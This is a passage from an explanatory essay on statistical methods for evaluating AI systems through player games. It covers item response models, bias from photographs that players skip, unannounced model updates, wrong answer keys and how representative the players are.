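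A failed comparison may also be due more to the set-up than to the AI. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn that an AI can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, for instance because people received more support than it did. If an AI fails Y items only because the game shrinks their images before sending them, sending full-size images might remove the DIF.

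The answer to this dispute can differ between tasks. An analyst can estimate an AI's ability on some kinds of item, then use that estimate and the human difficulties to predict its success on another kind. If the predictions are accurate, a single ability score is a useful summary for those items, however the AI solves them. If they are wrong, as they would have been on the chemistry test, separate scores for each kind of item are more informative than a place on the human scale.

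### Results that are missing for a reason

Item response models can handle missing results if the model already includes the reason they are missing. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) tested this in simulations. In one, which compared ten drugs, a mediocre drug appeared only in hospitals with mild cases and the best drug only in hospitals with severe ones. Average success rates ranked the mediocre drug sixth, although its true rank was ninth.

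Averages did worst in a simulation of security products, where a third of the product-attack pairs were missing and the attacks differed greatly in difficulty. In all 20 runs, the ranking by averages had a correlation of 0.809 with the true order, while a 2PL model recovered the order perfectly. Across 150 further combinations of missing data and difficulty gaps, the 2PL model's average correlation never fell below 0.993.

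Game data will rarely be as favourable as Kang's. Kang generated the results from the 2PL model itself, with hundreds of trials for each system and condition. Every system faced at least two conditions, and every condition had at least three systems. Whether a result was missing depended only on the system and the condition, and the model has parameters for both. Kang warns that other patterns of missing results may bias the estimates.

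Players can create such a pattern by choosing which photographs to attempt. Suppose they have a good idea for a question on half of the photographs, and succeed on 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. Their overall success rate is 50%. If they skip two thirds of the photographs where they have no good idea, and the game records only attempts, the rate rises to 65%. The AI then looks 0.62 logits easier to beat. If the developers add a skip button along with version 2, they will underestimate version 2's capability by that amount.

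A skill parameter cannot correct the bias from skipped photographs, because having an idea about a particular photograph is different from a player's general skill or the photograph's general difficulty. The same problem arises when players choose an opponent whose weakness they know, or quit for reasons the game does not record. The developers can measure the bias by disabling the skip button on a random selection of photographs. They should also record every photograph shown and count a skip as a failure to find an error.

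### An AI that changes without notice

The models treat the capability of an AI version as constant, and they treat each player's skill as constant unless the analyst adds terms for practice and fatigue. But companies can change the model, its instructions or its settings during a season without changing its name. Suppose an update makes errors 1 logit harder to find, and 60% of the games take place after it. The single capability parameter will come out near 0.6 logits above its value before the update, which is wrong for both periods.

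Jo and Wilson write the problem as a sum:

observed performance = capability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + noise

Averaging over many answers removes only the noise, not the effect of a question's wording. The estimate separates that effect from the item's difficulty by assuming that the effect averages to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question. A benchmark normally contains only one wording of each question, so it cannot provide that average.

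Games have an advantage because thousands of players phrase questions in their own ways. But players who hunt for errors look for wordings that confuse the AI, so the effects of wording will not average to zero. The resulting error rate applies when players are trying to make the AI fail, and is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use.

A company can account for silent changes to the AI by storing the exact model, instructions and settings with every game and giving each combination its own parameter. If an outside supplier runs the AI, asking it the same questions every day can reveal an unannounced change.

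### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key lower the ability estimates of strong respondents most. Suppose one AI truly answers 98% of questions correctly and another 90%, a gap of 1.7 logits. If 5% of the keys are wrong and neither AI's mistakes match them, the measured rates are 93.1% and 85.5%, and the gap shrinks to 0.83 logits, less than half its true size. A key that is accurate enough for weak AIs can therefore be too inaccurate for comparing strong ones.

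In many games, the players supply the answer key, which adds the false flags and missed errors described earlier. A majority vote among players removes careless mistakes but keeps common misconceptions, so an AI loses points for answering correctly where most players are wrong.

*ChemExplain* (2026) shows how to check an answer key. Eight chemists answered 600 questions without seeing the source material, and at least five of them chose the official answer on 94.0% of the questions. Two or three experts got 414 of the questions wrong. If another option had been equally correct, those experts should have agreed on it, but in 77.5% of cases they chose different wrong options. Two experts choosing at random among three wrong options would differ about 67% of the time, so the 77.5% gives no sign of a second correct answer.

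A full check of this kind takes a lot of work. An analyst can start with the items that discriminate poorly, since wrong keys are common among them. Whoever corrects the key should not know which AI will benefit.

### Which people the players stand for

People who choose to play a game may differ from the people a company wants to describe. Romero and colleagues cite a review that found three problems in many comparisons between humans and AI: small or convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and no measure of uncertainty.

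A skill difference between players and the general public affects estimates of how many errors people catch more than it affects comparisons between AI versions. Suppose players are 1 logit more skilled than the public and catch 73% of an AI's errors. The public would catch only 50%, so the players' raw rate makes the errors look much easier to spot than they are for most people. If a second version's errors are 0.8 logits harder, players would catch 55% of them and the public 31%. The gap between the versions is 0.8 logits in both groups, provided that the errors' difficulty is invariant between players and the public.

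Weighting the players by age or education can make them more representative of the population, but it cannot correct for their interest in puzzles if nobody recorded it. A better fix is to give the same anchor items to a small random sample of the public. If 200 people answered ten anchors each, their answers would estimate the public's average skill to within about 0.2 logits, provided that skill in the sample has a standard deviation of 1 and the anchors' difficulties are well established.

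### What a good fit leaves open

A model can predict every answer well even if its explanation of them is wrong. If enthusiasts play only against version 1 and newcomers only against version 2, a lower catch rate for version 2 could mean that its errors are harder to catch or that the newcomers are less skilled, and both explanations fit the data equally well. Showing that version 2 caused the drop requires estimating how the same players would have done against version 1. This takes random assignment or players who faced both versions, as well as a good fit.

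Takayama and Shimizu define ability as performance on one benchmark, run in one way, and say it should not be treated as a measure of general intelligence or reasoning. The AIs on a leaderboard are also not a random sample of all AIs, so a model's rank depends on which others were submitted.

Jo and Wilson therefore want evaluators to define capability before they choose a model. They offer an *Evaluation Card* for recording and justifying these decisions. For the photograph game, the definition might be how much harder it is for the same player to find an error in version 2 than in version 1, within 120 seconds, on everyday photographs and with the current instructions. This definition requires photographs to affect both versions equally, but it does not require people and AIs to share an ability. A claim that version 2 sees as well as the average adult would require a shared ability and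 a representative sample of adults.

The withheld data should also match the claim. Answers withheld at random come from the same players, photographs and weeks as the rest, so they are fairly easy to predict. Withholding all photographs of street signs, or the whole last month, tests whether the estimate carries over to new material or a later date. To claim that version 2 has better vision in general, a company would also need results from tasks outside the game.
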